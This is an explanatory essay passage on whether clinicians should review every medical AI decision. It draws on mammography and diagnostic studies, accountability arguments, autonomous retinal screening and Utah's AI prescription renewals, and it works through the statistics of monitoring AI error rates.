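Radiologists in the trial who used AI did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with no loss of specificity. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI is therefore unlikely to have increased interval cancers by much, but the trial does not show that it reduced them. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm.

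This is the strongest evidence here that automation bias does not necessarily make a programme less safe overall. If low scores led some radiologists to miss cancers they would otherwise have found, as Taib's experiment suggests, the AI made up for those misses by helping radiologists find other cancers.

But at least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial did not test what would happen if AI worked alone. It shows that a screening programme can safely remove many second readings, in one country and with one AI system.

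### What written cases leave out

Someone has already gathered and selected the information in a written case. The chest-pain patient may not mention that his pain began suddenly, and nobody will know that his blood pressure differs between his arms unless someone measures it in both. An AI that diagnoses torn aortas well from complete notes could still miss his if those details were never recorded. The radiologists in Agarwal's study also did better with clinical history than without it.

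In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. Language models given the scenarios directly identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their normal sources. Some left out important details when describing the scenario to the model, and others did not take up a correct suggestion.

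The participants were laypeople acting out an illness, and the models were from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, and the JAMA article lists gathering information among the tasks that AI already does well. But the experiment gives reason not to use scores on written cases to predict how an AI will perform with patients. It also suggests a narrower role for clinicians, who might contribute more by taking the history and examining the patient before the AI gives advice than by approving the advice afterwards.

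Another reason to keep some review is that software can repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it, while a doctor with a mistaken belief about torn aortas puts only her own patients at risk. Clinicians in one of those hospitals may notice something odd and report it, but they can't be the only protection. At one American hospital, nobody noticed for years that an alert about thyroid tests had stopped working.

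### Who answers for the decision

Patients also need someone who can explain a decision, reconsider it and take responsibility if it was wrong. Supporters of clinician review often assume that this person has to be the clinician who approved the recommendation. Toro-Tobon argues that the phrase "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on the clinician's review as a failsafe.

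Toro-Tobon and the JAMA article agree that clinicians may not catch the AI's errors. The JAMA article presents this as a reason to let AI work alone when it is good enough, while Toro-Tobon presents it as a reason not to let developers use the doctor as their safety system. Both could be right if developers had to accept responsibility for the decisions they wanted their software to make alone.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. A doctor with two minutes to approve 40 recommendations would be in this position. Her name is in the record, so the patient knows whom to complain to, but she can't have checked each recommendation in three seconds. A hospital that wants her to be answerable has to give her enough time, information and authority to reach a different decision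 from the system's.

### Three ways to organise review

Hospitals could have clinicians review every case, have them review selected cases, or let AI act alone while an outside group monitors its results.

| Arrangement | Main risk | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians review every case | They approve errors, override correct advice and use time that other patients need | Better results than AI alone, with ordinary workloads and realistic error rates |
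| Clinicians review selected cases | Serious errors occur among the cases nobody selected | Very few serious errors in a random sample of unreviewed cases |
| AI acts alone, with outside monitoring | Many patients receive wrong care before anyone notices a problem | Trials with real patients, and monitoring that finds failures quickly |

Clinicians are usually expected to review every case, so people seldom ask for evidence that review works. That evidence would be hard to get when the software is rarely wrong. In an earlier example, clinicians who checked every recommendation reduced the rate of harmful errors from 1% to about 0.9%. A trial would need around 150,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the MASAI trial had about 53,000 in each. Hospitals could more easily use planted test cases to measure how many errors clinicians catch, but they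 would also have to measure how often clinicians override correct advice. Where the software is wrong in 10% of cases, a much smaller trial could be enough, and review is also more likely to help.

Reviewing selected cases works best if the hospital knows where the software's errors cluster. The hospital should not select cases by the software's confidence alone, and it should include patients from groups on which the software hasn't been properly tested. It also needs to check a random sample of the rest. If independent reviewers found no serious errors in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate would be about 0.1%. That might be low enough for advice about seasonal allergies but too high for decisions about blood thinners.

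Autonomous AI already exists for narrow tasks. In 2018, the FDA authorised a system that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the images. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) had tested it with 900 people in primary care clinics. It detected 87% of those with more than mild disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 91% of the others. But many people with diabetes never have this examination, and for them the alternative to the system is no test. The company behind the system has also accepted liability for its performance, so someone can be held responsible even when no clinician reviews the result.

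Utah began a broader experiment in January 2026, when it allowed Doctronic's AI system to renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Even if they find no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%, so the state also needs good monitoring afterwards. Renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen is also much easier than diagnosing chest pain.

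Monitoring protects patients better when the right answers become known sooner. Suppose an autonomous system handles 1,000 patients a day, and an update raises its error rate from 0.5% to 4%. Independent reviewers check 50 random cases every day and raise an alarm if they find three or more errors among them. They would take about three days on average to detect the change, by which time the update would have caused about 110 extra errors. Without such a change, they would raise a false alarm about once every 16 months.

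If the right answers took three months to become known, as they might for a missed cancer, the update would cause more than 3,000 extra errors before reviewers could begin to detect the problem. Autonomous AI is therefore easiest to justify for decisions whose errors are discovered quickly and can still be corrected.
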